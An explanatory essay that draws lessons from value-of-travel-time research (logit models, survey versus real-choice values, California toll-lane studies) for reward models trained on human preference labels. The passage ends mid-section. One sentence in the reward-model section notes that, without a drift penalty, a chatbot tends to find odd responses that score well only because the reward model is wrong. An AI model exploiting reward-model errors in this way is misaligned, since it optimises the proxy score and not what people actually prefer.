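# Lessons from value of travel time research for learning human preferences from choices

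## How a choice between two options becomes a value or a reward

The value of travel time is the amount of money a traveller would pay to save a unit of time, usually an hour. Transport economists have estimated it since the 1960s, mainly from choices between faster, more expensive trips and slower, cheaper ones. They infer the value from which travellers choose each option and at what price.

Developers of AI systems now treat written answers in much the same way. They show people two answers to one question, record which answer each person prefers, and fit a statistical model that turns the preferences into scores. They then use the scores to train chatbots. The model is nearly the same as the one transport economists use, and those economists have had a long time to find out where its results are misleading.

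### Why governments need a price for an hour

A government deciding whether to build a road measures the costs in pounds and much of the expected benefit in minutes, so it needs a rate for converting minutes into pounds. The British Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025), the official guidance for such decisions, points appraisers to standard values for converting forecast time savings into money. These values matter because time savings are usually the largest single part of the benefits that appraisers express in money, as Batley, Bates and colleagues (2017) report in *New appraisal values of travel time saving and reliability in Great Britain*.

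Their survey produced the current British values. *Updating the Value of Travel Time* (Dekker, Batley and colleagues, 2025) gives the recommended values as £11.21 an hour for commuting and £5.12 an hour for other trips outside work. If a new road saves 10,000 commuters five minutes each per day, the total saving is about 833 hours, worth roughly £9,300 a day at the commuting value. If the true value is half as high, the benefit is also halved, and the road might not be worth building.

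Researchers estimate the value of travel time from people's choices because theory alone would not have produced the values they find. In the simplest economic theory, people can move time freely between work and leisure, so an hour saved on the road is worth an hour's pay after tax. *Valuation of Travel Time* (Small, 2012) explains that this fails because people may dislike their work more or less than the journey, and because many cannot choose their hours. Measured values for commuting average around half the gross wage.

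### Two kinds of data

Revealed preference data are choices people make in real life, where they experience the consequences. For example, a driver who takes the M6 Toll motorway near Birmingham instead of the free road beside it reveals something about how much they value their time. Stated preference data are choices or answers people give in a survey, where nothing happens to them as a result.

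The Department for Transport regards revealed preference as the most direct evidence, but it bases its recommended values on stated preference because good revealed data are hard to get. Longer journeys tend to both take more time and cost more, so analysts can't easily tell which of the two travellers were reacting to. Analysts also often have no record of the options travellers turned down. Dekker and colleagues describe how British research began in the 1960s with real choices of transport for the journey to work and moved to surveys in the 1980s. The most recent national study tried to check its results against the real choices of rail passengers who could pick between competing train companies on the same route, such as Birmingham to London. This helped only a little, because the analysts struggled to separate the value of time from a preference for one company over another.

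In a survey, the researcher writes the options, so time and cost can vary independently and both options are on record. But respondents don't spend any money, and doubts about whether people answer as they would act have "never gone away", as Dekker and colleagues put it.

### The boundary value

The simplest survey question offers two routes that differ only in time and cost. For example, the fast route might take 30 minutes and cost £5, while the slow one takes 45 minutes and costs £2. Dividing the £3 difference in cost by the 15-minute difference in time gives 20p a minute, or £12 an hour.

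The boundary value of this question is £12 an hour, the value of time at which a person would be indifferent between the routes. Someone who takes the fast route values their time at more than that, and someone who takes the slow route values it at less.

One answer shows only whether the traveller's value of time is above or below the boundary value, not how far it is from it. So researchers ask again with different numbers. If the fast route costs only £3.50, the boundary value drops to £6 an hour, and a traveller who pays at £6 but refuses at £12 must have a value between the two. The questions have to cover a wide range of boundary values because some people have very low or very high values of time. In the car version of the survey by Batley and colleagues, the boundary values ran from £0.15 to £372 an hour.

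People's answers are sometimes inconsistent, though. The same person may pay for speed at £12 and then refuse at £10, perhaps because they misread a figure, thought of a different trip, or were close to indifferent and more or less guessed. No single value of time fits both answers. Excluding everyone who answers this way would remove a lot of people, so researchers usually include the inconsistency in the model.

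### Random utility and the logit formula

In a random utility model people choose the option with the highest utility, and utility has a part the analyst can explain and a random part. For the two routes, the explained part V can be as simple as

V = −(a × minutes) − (b × pounds)

Here a is the time coefficient, the utility lost with each minute of travel, and b is the cost coefficient, the utility lost with each pound. The random part stands for everything else that swayed the choice. Analysts usually assume that it follows a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, independently for each option. The attraction of this assumption is that the difference between two such random terms follows a logistic distribution, which gives a short formula for the probability of choosing the fast route:

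P(fast) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ × (V(fast) − V(slow))))

This is the binary logit. The scale, μ, measures how strongly choices respond to utility differences relative to the random part. When μ is high, people nearly always take the option with the higher V, and as μ falls towards zero, the probability of choosing either option approaches 50%.

The value of time follows from asking what trade would leave V unchanged. One extra minute lowers V by a. Paying one pound less raises V by b, so to make up for the minute the traveller needs a/b pounds. The value of travel time is therefore the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient:

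value of time = a / b

Dividing utility per minute by utility per pound gives pounds per minute, the right unit for a value of time. Small gets the same ratio for an early model of how commuters travel, with the wage rate as an extra factor.

The formula also contains the boundary value. For the two routes above,

V(fast) − V(slow) = 15a − 3b = 15b × (a/b − 3/15)

The last bracket is the traveller's value of time minus the boundary value of the question. When the two are equal, the bracket is zero and the traveller chooses each route with probability one half. The boundary value therefore still separates people who are more likely to choose the fast route from people who are more likely to choose the slow one, but people on either side may sometimes choose the other route.

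### Why the scale drops out

Because μ multiplies both coefficients in the formula, we can estimate only the products μa and μb from choices alone, not a, b and μ separately. A population with strong feelings and erratic answers can produce exactly the same data as one with mild feelings and steady answers. Analysts therefore fix μ at 1, so the coefficients they estimate are really μa and μb.

For the value of time this does no harm, because

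μa / μb = a / b

In an invented example, a is 0.06 per minute and b is 0.40 per pound, so the value of time is 15p a minute, or £9 an hour. The slow route takes 45 minutes and costs £2. The fast route takes 30 minutes, and its fare varies.

| Fare on the fast route | Boundary value | Share choosing fast, μ = 1 | Share choosing fast, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3.50 | £6 an hour | 57% | 95% |
| £4.25 | £9 an hour | 50% | 50% |
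| £5.00 | £12 an hour | 43% | 5% |

The two populations behave very differently, but both split evenly at £9. The boundary value at which the share crosses one half gives the value of time, and the steepness of the crossing gives the scale. Separating the value of time from the scale requires at least two different boundary values. From the last row alone, a 43% share might mean a value of time just under £12 with steady choices, or one far under £12 with noisy choices.

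μ has to be the same across the questions, because a model with a single μ can get the ratio wrong if people answer some questions more erratically than others. Dekker and colleagues describe a rival model, random valuation, which puts the noise on the traveller's value of time and the boundary value instead of on the utility of each route. It generally fits the survey answers better and gives a lower value of time. They write that the most likely reason is that its noise, in utility terms, grows with the number of minutes at stake, and a standard model that ignores this may inflate the value. Britain and Norway use random valuation for their official figures, while Germany and the Netherlands use random utility. The same problem arises when an analyst pools survey answers with real trips, since the two sources can differ in scale.

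The formula also gives everyone the same a and b, but people differ in what they value. Economists call this heterogeneity, and it is distinct from noise in one person's choices. A mixed logit allows for heterogeneity by letting the coefficients vary across people according to an estimated distribution. The formula also leaves out reference dependence, the tendency to value an option by its gains and losses from a starting point, usually with more weight on losses.

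### Reward models and preference datasets

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This training alone does not make the model helpful, and for many requests nobody can write down what a correct answer would be. In the introductory lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert gives the example of two chatbots that each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can say which poem is better even though neither is right or wrong.

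A preference dataset is a large collection of such judgements. Each entry holds a prompt (the user's request), two or more responses, and a record of which response somebody preferred. The people who make these judgements are called annotators, and many are paid. Lambert puts a typical contract with a data supplier at around $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away while the two sides settle what they want. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, note that annotators generally get detailed instructions on which styles or values to prioritise, so their choices do not simply reflect their own taste. Some annotators can also rate how much better one response is. For early versions of Anthropic's model Claude, they used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Most developers then reduce the rating to "chosen"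 and "rejected" before training.

A reward model is trained on these judgements to score an AI system's responses. Developers often build it from a language model. They replace the final layer, which produces words, with one that produces a single number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. They then adjust the network until the scores make the annotators' recorded preferences as probable as possible. The trained reward model can score millions of responses that no human will read, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot or to select among its answers.

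### The same logit

To get from scores to probabilities, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to one prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the binary logit for the two routes, with r in place of V and μ set to 1. It predicts that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and about 88% of the time when they differ by 2.

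In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) identifies the reward model's formula as a binary logit and traces it to the economist Daniel McFadden's work on choice in the 1970s. In the teaching slides *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo writes the travel model and the Bradley–Terry model in the same notation and tells students that "utility" in one literature is "reward" in the other. The slides also mention that McFadden used an early choice model to predict demand for the San Francisco area's BART railway before it was built.

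Reward models and travel choice models also share a derivation. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents reward modelling as a random utility model in which Gumbel noise gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Gaussian (bell-curve) noise gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model instead, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025). Travel researchers call this model the probit.

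The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability. Scores therefore have no natural zero, and a score of 3 on one prompt need not mean a better answer than a score of 2 on another. The problem is worse when annotators never compare responses from different domains. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that the data then give no basis for comparing utilities across domains. Travel models have the same limitation, but it rarely matters because a traveller chooses between routes for a single trip.

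### A reward has no price

The first difference is that a response has no price attribute. The traveller's options had prices in pounds, so the analyst could divide the time coefficient by the cost coefficient, which cancelled the scale. A reward model has no cost coefficient to divide by, so its scores stay in units of label noise.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reveals the hidden assumption by deriving Bradley–Terry from a more general model. One of the conditions is that the logistic noise has a spread of exactly 1. (Statisticians call this spread the "scale parameter", but a large spread means a low scale in the travel researcher's sense.) Nobody has measured this spread, and setting it to 1 is a convention, like setting μ to 1 in the travel model, except that here no later step cancels it.

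Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B 62 times in 100. The fitted score gap is about 0.5, whether A is only slightly better, A is much better but the annotators were tired, or 62 people in 100 firmly prefer A and the other 38 firmly prefer B.

This is harmless for ranking responses. If every score doubles, a developer who generates sixteen answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will keep the same answer, and the reward model will put the same share of pairs in the right order.

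It stops being harmless when the reward has to be weighed against something else, and in the standard training method it does. Developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses but subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Without the penalty the chatbot tends to find odd responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Rawat gives the objective as

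average reward − λ × drift

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution has a simple form. The trained model should produce each response with a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(reward / λ)

The effect of training therefore depends on the size of the reward relative to λ. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce A or B, and λ is 0.5. With a score gap of 1, A becomes about 7.4 times as likely as B after training. If noisier labels had reduced the fitted gap to 0.5, A would become only 2.7 times as likely. Careless labelling would then make training change the chatbot less, even though the responses and how much people actually like them are the same.

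Labels can be noisy without being weak evidence. With a million erratic labels, a developer can know very precisely that A beats B 62% of the time, but the reward gap will still be 0.5, and more data will not widen it. Moving the model less because the labels are noisy is therefore hard to defend as caution about weak evidence, even though Rawat describes a reading in which the starting model is a prior belief and the reward is evidence.

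A developer can correct an overall error in scale by trying several values of λ and keeping the one that works, but this can't correct a scale that varies. If annotators label coding answers carefully and poems haphazardly, training with a single λ will change the chatbot's coding answers a lot and its poems only a little, even if nobody intended it. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the chatbot on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model, has the same problem. In its formula, λ is inside the logistic function, in the same place as μ in the travel model.

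A developer could instead collect the missing unit. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gathered 25,000 judgements of responses by asking people about their willingness to pay, a method from experimental economics. The paper argues that choosing the best model, as opposed to the best response, requires knowing how much better one response is than another. For example, a chatbot that is slightly better than its rival on nine prompts and disastrous on the tenth still wins nine comparisons out of ten. The paper found that training with the added information led to better results on later benchmarks than training on plain comparisons. That is encouraging, but there is a long-standing question of whether people would actually pay the amount they name, here for a paragraph of text.

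### A response is not a short list of attributes

The other difference is what goes into the model. In the simplest travel survey, a route consists of two numbers, both chosen by the researcher. The boundary value depends on that control, which is easily lost. Dekker and colleagues point out that the boundary value becomes meaningless once a question includes a third attribute, such as crowding, because travellers may be paying the extra fare for comfort as well as time.

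Two chatbot responses to the same prompt can differ in accuracy, length, tone, layout and many other ways at once, and no one designed these differences to be independent. If the more accurate answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, the analyst will struggle to separate the effect of accuracy from that of length, just as with real journeys, where time and cost rise together. According to Lambert, the single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they used.

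The network that maps text to a score has no time or cost coefficient to inspect. In the travel model, a cost coefficient with the wrong sign would reveal a problem, since few people prefer to pay more. If a reward model has come to favour long answers, there is no such obvious sign, so someone has to suspect the problem and test for it.

### What "revealed" means in each field

The two fields share a vocabulary but use some of its terms differently. Like travel researchers, Koyejo uses "revealed preference" for real choices and "stated preference" for choices made under experimental conditions. *Agentic-Priors* (2026), an AI paper that tests its method partly on travel data, does the same. It calls only its London trip diaries "revealed" and the rest of its data, including a survey about a proposed Swiss high-speed line, "stated".

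Other AI papers use "stated" for descriptions of preferences and "revealed" for choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) counts choices that people made in an experiment as revealed, and finds that on average an AI system learns more about a person from these choices than from stated preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studies language models. Their "stated" preferences are answers to abstract questions about which of two values matters more, and their "revealed" preferences are the actions they pick in made-up dilemmas. A travel researcher would call both stated, because neither the answers nor the choices have real consequences.

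A paid annotator's label reveals a preference in the sense of *Mind the Gap*, because the annotator picks between two concrete responses. But a travel researcher would class the label as stated, because the annotator did not need the answer and will not have to act on it. The label may be further from a real choice than a travel survey answer is, because the annotator is also following somebody else's instructions. The closest equivalent to data on real trips would be what chatbot users do for their own purposes. Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* treats acts such as closing the tab halfway through an answer as likely revealed preferences, but thumbs up or down as tainted by stated ones.

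The travel definition is more useful for judging data because it depends on whether choices have consequences. Travel researchers use the term "hypothetical bias" for the difference between values estimated from survey choices and values estimated from choices with real consequences. Anyone who classifies annotators' labels as "revealed" is likely to assume that this bias can't arise.

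## California toll lanes: what commuters paid and what they said they would pay

Measuring hypothetical bias requires a choice that similar people face both in real life and in a survey. Two motorways in southern California have offered such a choice since the 1990s. On each, drivers choose between tolled express lanes and adjacent free lanes that are congested every morning. Older studies of real choices mostly compared driving with public transport. Ghosh (2001) points out in *Valuing Time and Reliability* that these studies often ignored comfort and convenience, which biased their values upwards. On the toll roads, drivers use the same car and reach the same destination in either lane.

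### State Route 91

The better-known study covers ten miles of State Route 91 (SR91) in Orange County, near Los Angeles, with four free lanes and two express lanes in each direction. Drivers needed an account and an electronic tag to use the express lanes. A private operator set the toll, which varied by hour on a published schedule, and charged half for cars with three or more people.

In *Uncovering the Distribution of Motorists' Preferences for Travel Time and Reliability*, Small, Winston and Yan (2005) first measured how much time drivers saved by paying the toll. Students repeatedly drove the free lanes and timed their trips. Traffic in the express lanes always flowed freely, so the same trip there took about 8 minutes. Between 5 and 9 a.m. the median saving averaged 3.3 minutes. The express lanes also reduced the risk of unusually long delays. The researchers measured this benefit as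 the difference between the 80th percentile of the time saving and the median.

The real choices came from 522 people who described their actual trips, 438 in a telephone survey and 84 in a mail survey. About a quarter of them used the express lanes. A follow-up mail survey presented each respondent with up to eight hypothetical scenarios, and 81 people gave 633 answers. Only 55 people appear in both data sets, so the comparison is mostly between different people.

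The *Supplement to “Uncovering the Distribution of Motorists’ Preferences for Travel Time and Reliability”* reproduces one of the scenarios. The free lanes take 25 minutes and the express lanes 15, for a toll of $3.75. Unexpected delays of ten minutes or more happen one day in five on the free lanes and one day in twenty on the express lanes. Dividing the toll by the time saved gives $22.50 an hour, but the toll also buys fewer delays, so commuters who value their time at less than that might still pay it. The researchers therefore needed a model to separate the value of saving time from the value of avoiding delays.

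The median value of time estimated from commuters' real choices was $21.46 an hour, about 93% of the average wage. The estimate from their survey choices was $11.92 an hour.

On SR91, drivers paid more to save time than survey respondents said they would. This is surprising because one might expect people to be more generous with hypothetical money. Brownstone and Small (2004), in *Valuing Time and Reliability*, note that environmental economists worry about such generosity when they ask hypothetical questions.

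Readers can check the result against the published coefficients. For real choices, utility falls by about 0.69 per minute of travel at the median trip distance, and by 1.87 per dollar for households earning under $60,000. For survey choices, it falls by about 0.20 per minute and 1.00 per dollar.

real choices: 0.69 / 1.87 = $0.37 a minute, or about $22 an hour

survey choices: 0.20 / 1.00 = $0.20 a minute, or about $12 an hour

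These differ slightly from the published medians, which take account of the spread of incomes, distances and tastes.

### How sure is the gap?

The 90% confidence intervals overlap a good deal, running from $11.47 to $29.32 for the real choices and from $7.09 to $21.06 for the survey choices. Yet Brownstone and Small call the difference statistically significant. They were working from a 2002 draft of the SR91 study, which had narrower intervals than the published version. The draft's median was $20 for real choices, with an interval of $15 to $26, and $9 for survey choices.

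The overlap between the two intervals doesn't rule out a significant difference. If the errors in the two medians are independent and roughly normally distributed, the $9.54 difference has a standard error of about $7, so it isn't significant at the usual threshold. But both medians come from a single model, so their errors may well be correlated, and the true standard error could be larger or smaller. On the SR91 figures alone, a gap is likely but not certain.

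Evidence from a second road, Interstate 15 (I-15) north of San Diego, makes this more convincing. Solo drivers there could pay to use eight miles of carpool lanes. The toll could change every six minutes, between 50 cents and $8, to keep the lanes moving. Ghosh used a telephone survey from autumn 1999 that asked drivers about their last trip and then asked one hypothetical question, whether they would pay a certain toll to save a certain number of minutes.

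The data on drivers who already had an electronic pass include 266 real choices and 306 survey answers, mostly from the same people. Differences between the people who chose and the people who answered therefore can't explain much of the gap between the choices and the answers, which is an advantage over the SR91 data.

| Road | Real choices, $ an hour | Survey choices, $ an hour | Range in brackets |
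|---|---|---|---|
| SR91 | 21.46 (11.47 to 29.32) | 11.92 (7.09 to 21.06) | 90% confidence interval |
| I-15, pass holders | 40.58 (29.12 to 46.77) | 16.12 (12.76 to 20.94) | middle half of 1,000 simulated estimates |

The I-15 ranges don't overlap, but they cover only the middle half of the simulated estimates, so they are much narrower than 90% intervals would be. Brownstone and Small report that a different model, fitted jointly to real and survey choices from 456 I-15 commuters, gave a median for real choices three times the median for survey choices.

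The $40 figure is probably too high, though. Drivers on I-15 take an unusually high toll as a sign of bad traffic ahead, so some of them respond to a higher toll by paying it. A model that ignores this makes drivers look less sensitive to cost than they are, which inflates the value of time. Ghosh explains the problem, but the model behind the $40 doesn't correct for it. A later model of pass holders in the same dissertation does, and it also includes the reliability of the free lanes and a few other changes. Its median is $26.62, which lowers the ratio to the survey value from about 2.5 to about 1.7, close to the ratio on SR91.

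### Pooling real choices and survey answers

The SR91 team wanted to estimate how much drivers differ from each other, as well as the two medians. Neither the real choices nor the survey answers were good enough by themselves to estimate those differences, so the team did not fit a separate model to each source.

On SR91, as on most real journeys, time and cost tend to be correlated, because the operator charges most when the free lanes are slowest. Each driver also contributed just one real choice to the model. A driver might pay $3 to save four minutes because they value their time highly or because of something the analyst doesn't know about, and the analyst can't tell which from a single choice.

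The survey had neither problem, since the researchers chose the tolls and times themselves and got up to eight answers per person. Small, Winston and Yan (2006), in *Differentiated Road Pricing, Express Lanes, and Carpools*, explain that the pattern across a person's answers lets them infer that person's preferences. Someone who says they would pay in seven of eight scenarios, at very different tolls, is probably not answering at random.

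The pooled model has one equation for each source. In simplified form, the advantage of the express lanes to driver i is

real trip: c + (a + dᵢ) × minutes saved − b × toll + noise

survey question: c′ + (a′ + dᵢ) × minutes saved − b′ × toll + noise′

Both equations also contain a reliability term and some personal characteristics. The researchers built the model in the following way.

1. They gave each source its own average time coefficient (a and a′), its own cost coefficient (b and b′) and its own constant. The two values of time, a/b and a′/b′, can therefore differ as much as the data require.
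2. They gave each source its own amount of noise. Taking the real choices in the mail survey as the benchmark, with a scale of 1, they estimated a scale of 1.34 for the survey answers and 0.41 for the real choices in the telephone survey. The survey answers were therefore somewhat less erratic than the benchmark, and the telephone data much more so.
3. They let each driver's time coefficient depart from the average by a personal amount, dᵢ, and assumed that these departures have the same spread in both sources. This is the shared heterogeneity, and it is where the survey answers help most.
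4. They let a person's general liking for the express lanes carry over from real trips to survey answers.

The model is a mixed logit. Nobody observes dᵢ, so the computer draws thousands of possible values for each person, calculates how probable that person's choices would be under each draw, and averages those probabilities. It then adjusts the coefficients to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

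Small and colleagues tried to estimate the unexplained differences between drivers from the real choices alone, but the calculation did not reach a stable answer. When they left those differences out, the real-choice results were almost the same with or without the survey data. So the survey answers added information about how drivers differ without lowering the real-choice values towards the survey ones.

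The fourth step also showed that people's real choices and survey answers were strongly correlated. The survey apparently identified who likes the express lanes, even though it gave a much lower value of time.

The third step is the weakest. It assumes that personal departures have the same standard deviation, about 0.17, in both sources. That is a quarter of the average time coefficient for real trips, but more than four-fifths of the average for survey answers. Partly because of this assumption, the survey values of time look far more spread out relative to the median than the real ones. The assumption also means that much of the evidence on how people in a much larger group differ comes from 81 people.

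### Why a different scale cannot explain the gap

The two sources differ in how noisy they are, which might seem to explain the gap. Survey respondents may have the same values as drivers and differ only in how carefully they choose. If so, the difference in scale would account for the gap, and there would be no bias to explain.

This can't work, because the value of time is the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient, so multiplying both by the same number leaves the survey value at 20 cents a minute. The survey coefficients are 0.20 for time and 1.00 for cost, while those for real choices are 0.69 and 1.87. Multiplying the survey coefficients by 1.87 makes the cost coefficients match, but the time coefficient is then only 0.37. Multiplying them by 3.45 makes the time coefficients match, but the cost coefficient is then 3.45, which is too high.

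Brownstone and Small provide an example, although they were testing something else. They compared three models of 601 survey answers from SR91. The first model assumed no unexplained differences between people, the second allowed for some, and the third allowed for more.

| Unexplained differences between people | Cost coefficient, per dollar | Time coefficient, per minute | Mean value of time, $ an hour |
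|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | −0.10 | 12.55 |
| In liking for the express lanes | −1.06 | −0.22 | 12.35 |
| Also in the weight on time and delays | −1.38 | −0.28 | 12.08 |

Both coefficients nearly triple from the first model to the last, but the value of time hardly changes. The first model treats lasting differences between people as noise. Accounting for those differences leaves less noise, which raises the scale.

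The same thing happens in the pooled model. In the supplement, Small and colleagues try four versions with different assumptions about which coefficients the two sources share. The estimated scale of the same 633 survey answers ranges from 0.88 to 2.22, but the median value of time from real choices stays between $21.46 and $22.23.

An analyst who pools two sources should therefore let the scale differ and check whether the ratios do too. If the ratios differ, a model that forces them to be equal will produce a compromise that fits neither source. Reward models fitted to two sources of labels face a similar limit, because rescaling the scores from one source changes the size of all the gaps between them but not which gaps are larger.

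The ratio also doesn't show whether the two sources differ in how much a minute counts or how much a dollar counts. Small and colleagues found that they could have given both sources the same cost coefficients without a significantly worse fit. A dollar would then count equally in both, and the entire gap would come from how much a minute counts, which would make sense if people were misjudging time rather than money. This is only a hint, because the relative scale is so uncertain that the data can't rule out much.

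### Do drivers misjudge how much time they save?

Brownstone and Small report that drivers on both SR91 and I-15 typically believed the express lanes could save them about twice as much time as the measured savings. Drivers may be thinking of delays along their whole trip, including stretches without an express lane, or time in traffic may feel longer than it is.

This could account for the size of the gap. Suppose a driver pays $2 to save 5 minutes but believes the saving is 10. The analyst uses the measured time and records $2 for 5 minutes, or $24 an hour. Later the driver answers a survey question about saving 10 minutes. The driver pictures the familiar delay that feels like 10 minutes and again agrees to pay $2. The analyst now records $12 an hour, half the earlier value, even though the driver has behaved consistently.

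Ghosh tested part of this on I-15, where drivers overestimated the time saving by nearly 11 minutes on average. He added each person's error, the perceived saving minus the measured one, to his model of real choices. Pass holders with larger errors were more likely to take the express lanes, as the explanation predicts. But the value of time from real choices did not fall towards the survey value, and its median was still about $35.

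His coefficients also suggest that drivers give less weight to minutes they only imagine saving than to minutes they actually save. For a pass holder choosing between lanes, an extra minute of error in the estimated time savings added about 0.10 to the appeal of the express lanes, while an extra measured minute added 0.23. Rough reporting may explain part of this difference, since the answers clustered at 15 and 20 minutes. The errors may also result from the choice instead of causing it, because someone who pays every morning has a reason to believe that the lane saves a lot of time. Ghosh concedes that he couldn't rule this out.

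He also left the survey half of the explanation untested. If that half is right, the drivers who exaggerate most should give the lowest values in the survey, because they take the survey's stated minutes to mean the shortest real delays. Brownstone and Small say this had yet to be studied.

Peer, Knockaert and colleagues (2014), in *Over-reporting vs. overreacting*, later studied commuters in a real-life experiment on avoiding the rush hour. These commuters overstated their travel times by a factor of 1.5 on average. The researchers then checked whether each driver's error matched how that driver scheduled trips, both in reality and in hypothetical choices. The working-paper version, *Overreporting vs. Overreacting*, reports no robust evidence in either case that drivers behave as if they misperceive travel times to a similar extent. People may exaggerate when a researcher asks how long a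 trip takes and still act on a fairly accurate sense of it.

*The Value of Urgency* (Bento, Roth and Waxman, 2020) covers the newer express lanes in Los Angeles, where signs at the entrances began to display the predicted time saving partway through the study period. The part of the payment that did not depend on the minutes saved then went up. If drivers had been paying because they overestimated the time saving, the signs should have made them less willing to pay.

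Misperception therefore looks like a weaker explanation for the gap than it did in 2005, when Small and colleagues suggested it.

### Running late

Brownstone and Small also suggest that people plan badly in real life but not in surveys. A driver intends to take the free lanes, leaves home too late, and has to pay the toll to get to work on time. The same driver isn't running late when filling in a survey, and so picks the cheap option. Brownstone and Small had no data to test this, but they proposed looking at unforeseen changes of schedule, such as a childcare emergency.

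The Los Angeles study comes closer to a test. Bento and colleagues followed drivers who used the express lanes repeatedly, and split the tolls into a part that grew with the minutes saved, a part for reliability and a fixed part. In the morning peak, drivers paid an average of $3.73 to save 4.3 minutes. That is $52 an hour, which would be an extraordinary value of time. But $3.24 of the toll, or 87%, was the fixed part, which the researchers call the value of urgency. They estimated the value of time itself at only $8.19 an hour. They suggest that surveys miss urgency because they typically ask about an average day.

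Drivers who pay because they are late may have planned well and still have a good reason to pay, such as a sick child. Bento and colleagues can't distinguish these drivers from those who planned badly. Their data also cover only people who paid, so they can't tell how many equally hurried drivers stayed in the free lanes.

It is also doubtful that this explains much of the SR91 gap. In the mail survey there, 87% of drivers made the same choice every day of the week, and nearly all the others varied on only one day. If last-minute panic had caused most of the payments, drivers should have switched more often. If urgent trips in the busiest hour had inflated the value of time, controlling for that hour should have lowered it. Instead, the median from real choices rose to $27.44 when Small and colleagues added a control for trips between 7 and 8 a.m.

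Ghosh found a third reason that measured time savings could mislead the analyst. Almost 90% of the toll users he asked said that without the express lanes they would have left home earlier, mostly by 10 to 15 minutes. Drivers overestimated the time they saved by about the same amount. They may have been counting the extra time they gained at home because they no longer had to allow for unusually bad traffic. When Ghosh added the change in departure time to a model of real choices, the estimated value of time stayed well above the survey figure. A proper test would model the choices of lane and departure time together, but he didn't have the data to do this.

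### Did the survey questions hold the answers down?

Values from surveys can depend heavily on the range of tolls and times that researchers offer, and Brownstone and Small cite this as a reason to doubt them. In the simplest case, a survey never offers a trade expensive enough to reveal a high value of time. Ghosh checked for this problem. His questions went up to $6 to save 5 minutes, a boundary value of $72 an hour, and he spread respondents fairly evenly across the combinations. So a lack of expensive trades does not explain the low survey values on I-15.

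His telephone question didn't mention how unpredictable the free lanes were. When he added an estimate of this unpredictability for each driver, the median survey value was $13.63, still far below the real-choice values. The SR91 survey also found a gap, even though it stated the risk of delay.

The design of the surveys could still explain part of the gap. A range of tolls can influence answers without capping them, for instance by suggesting what a normal toll is. The SR91 scenario shown above offered a saving of 10 minutes, while the median saving on the actual road peaked at 5.6 minutes. Respondents were therefore judging a larger saving than drivers usually paid for, and a minute may not be worth the same in both cases. Neither Californian study varied its questions to test these effects, though researchers in Britain later did. Two roads in one region also can't show whether the gap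 is general. Studies of taxis, ride-hailing and driving simulators are better suited to that question.

### Which value should a planner use?

Brownstone and Small write that they cannot say "with any certainty" which kind of data is more trustworthy. They still prefer real choices for planning, mainly for a reason that holds whatever causes the gap. Planners forecast how much clock time a road will save, and the model of real choices also measures clock time. Brownstone and Small conclude that using survey values will undervalue projects that relieve congestion.

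In the invented example above, a driver paid $2 to save 5 minutes that felt like 10. The real-choice value of $24 an hour correctly predicts that the same driver would pay $2 in tolls for a new road that saves 5 minutes, even though the driver overestimates the time saved. With the survey value of $12 an hour, a planner would wrongly predict $1.

But this holds only if drivers on the new road misjudge time, or run late, in much the same way as the drivers in the data. It also works better for predicting payments than for measuring benefits. If the driver pays $2 only because they mistakenly believe the toll saves 10 minutes, the true benefit of the 5 minutes is closer to $1. Brownstone and Small apply their argument to benefits as well, which is harder to defend if misperception is the cause.

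If urgency is the cause, drivers do benefit, but not in proportion to the minutes they save. A driver who pays $3 to avoid missing a meeting gets something worth $3, whether the lane saves four minutes or eight. Converting that payment into an hourly rate and applying it to a new bypass would overstate the benefit to drivers who aren't in a hurry.

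## Taxi, ride-hailing and simulator studies with real time and money

On SR91, commuters paid about 1.8 times what survey respondents said they would pay. If that ratio held everywhere, planners could keep using surveys and multiply the results by 1.8. The official British value for commuting, which comes from a survey, would rise from £11.21 an hour to about £20.

Very few studies can show whether the Californian ratio is typical. *Stated Choices and Simulated Experiences* (Fayyaz, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 57 articles on hypothetical bias in four branches of economics. Only 14 of the articles were about transport. Only four of those compared a survey with choices people made in everyday life without a researcher's involvement, and all four used the Californian toll roads.

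Studies that used weaker comparisons mostly point in the same direction. Tsoleridis, Choudhury and Hess (2022), in *Deriving transport appraisal values from emerging revealed preference data*, cite two analyses that pooled results from many countries and years. Both found lower values of time in surveys than in real choices. This may be because some respondents exaggerate how much they mind paying, hoping to discourage officials from introducing a toll. But Fayyaz and colleagues reviewed individual comparisons in transport and found that most reported a significant difference, though not always in the same direction.

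### The same five choices in a survey and a simulator

Fayyaz and colleagues tested whether people choose differently when their choices have consequences and everything else stays the same. The Californian data can't show this, because the surveys offered different times and tolls from those drivers faced on the road. So the researchers gave 74 people in Sydney the same five choices twice, once in an online survey and once in a driving simulator, without telling them that the choices were the same. Of these people, 43 did the survey first and 31 did the simulator first.

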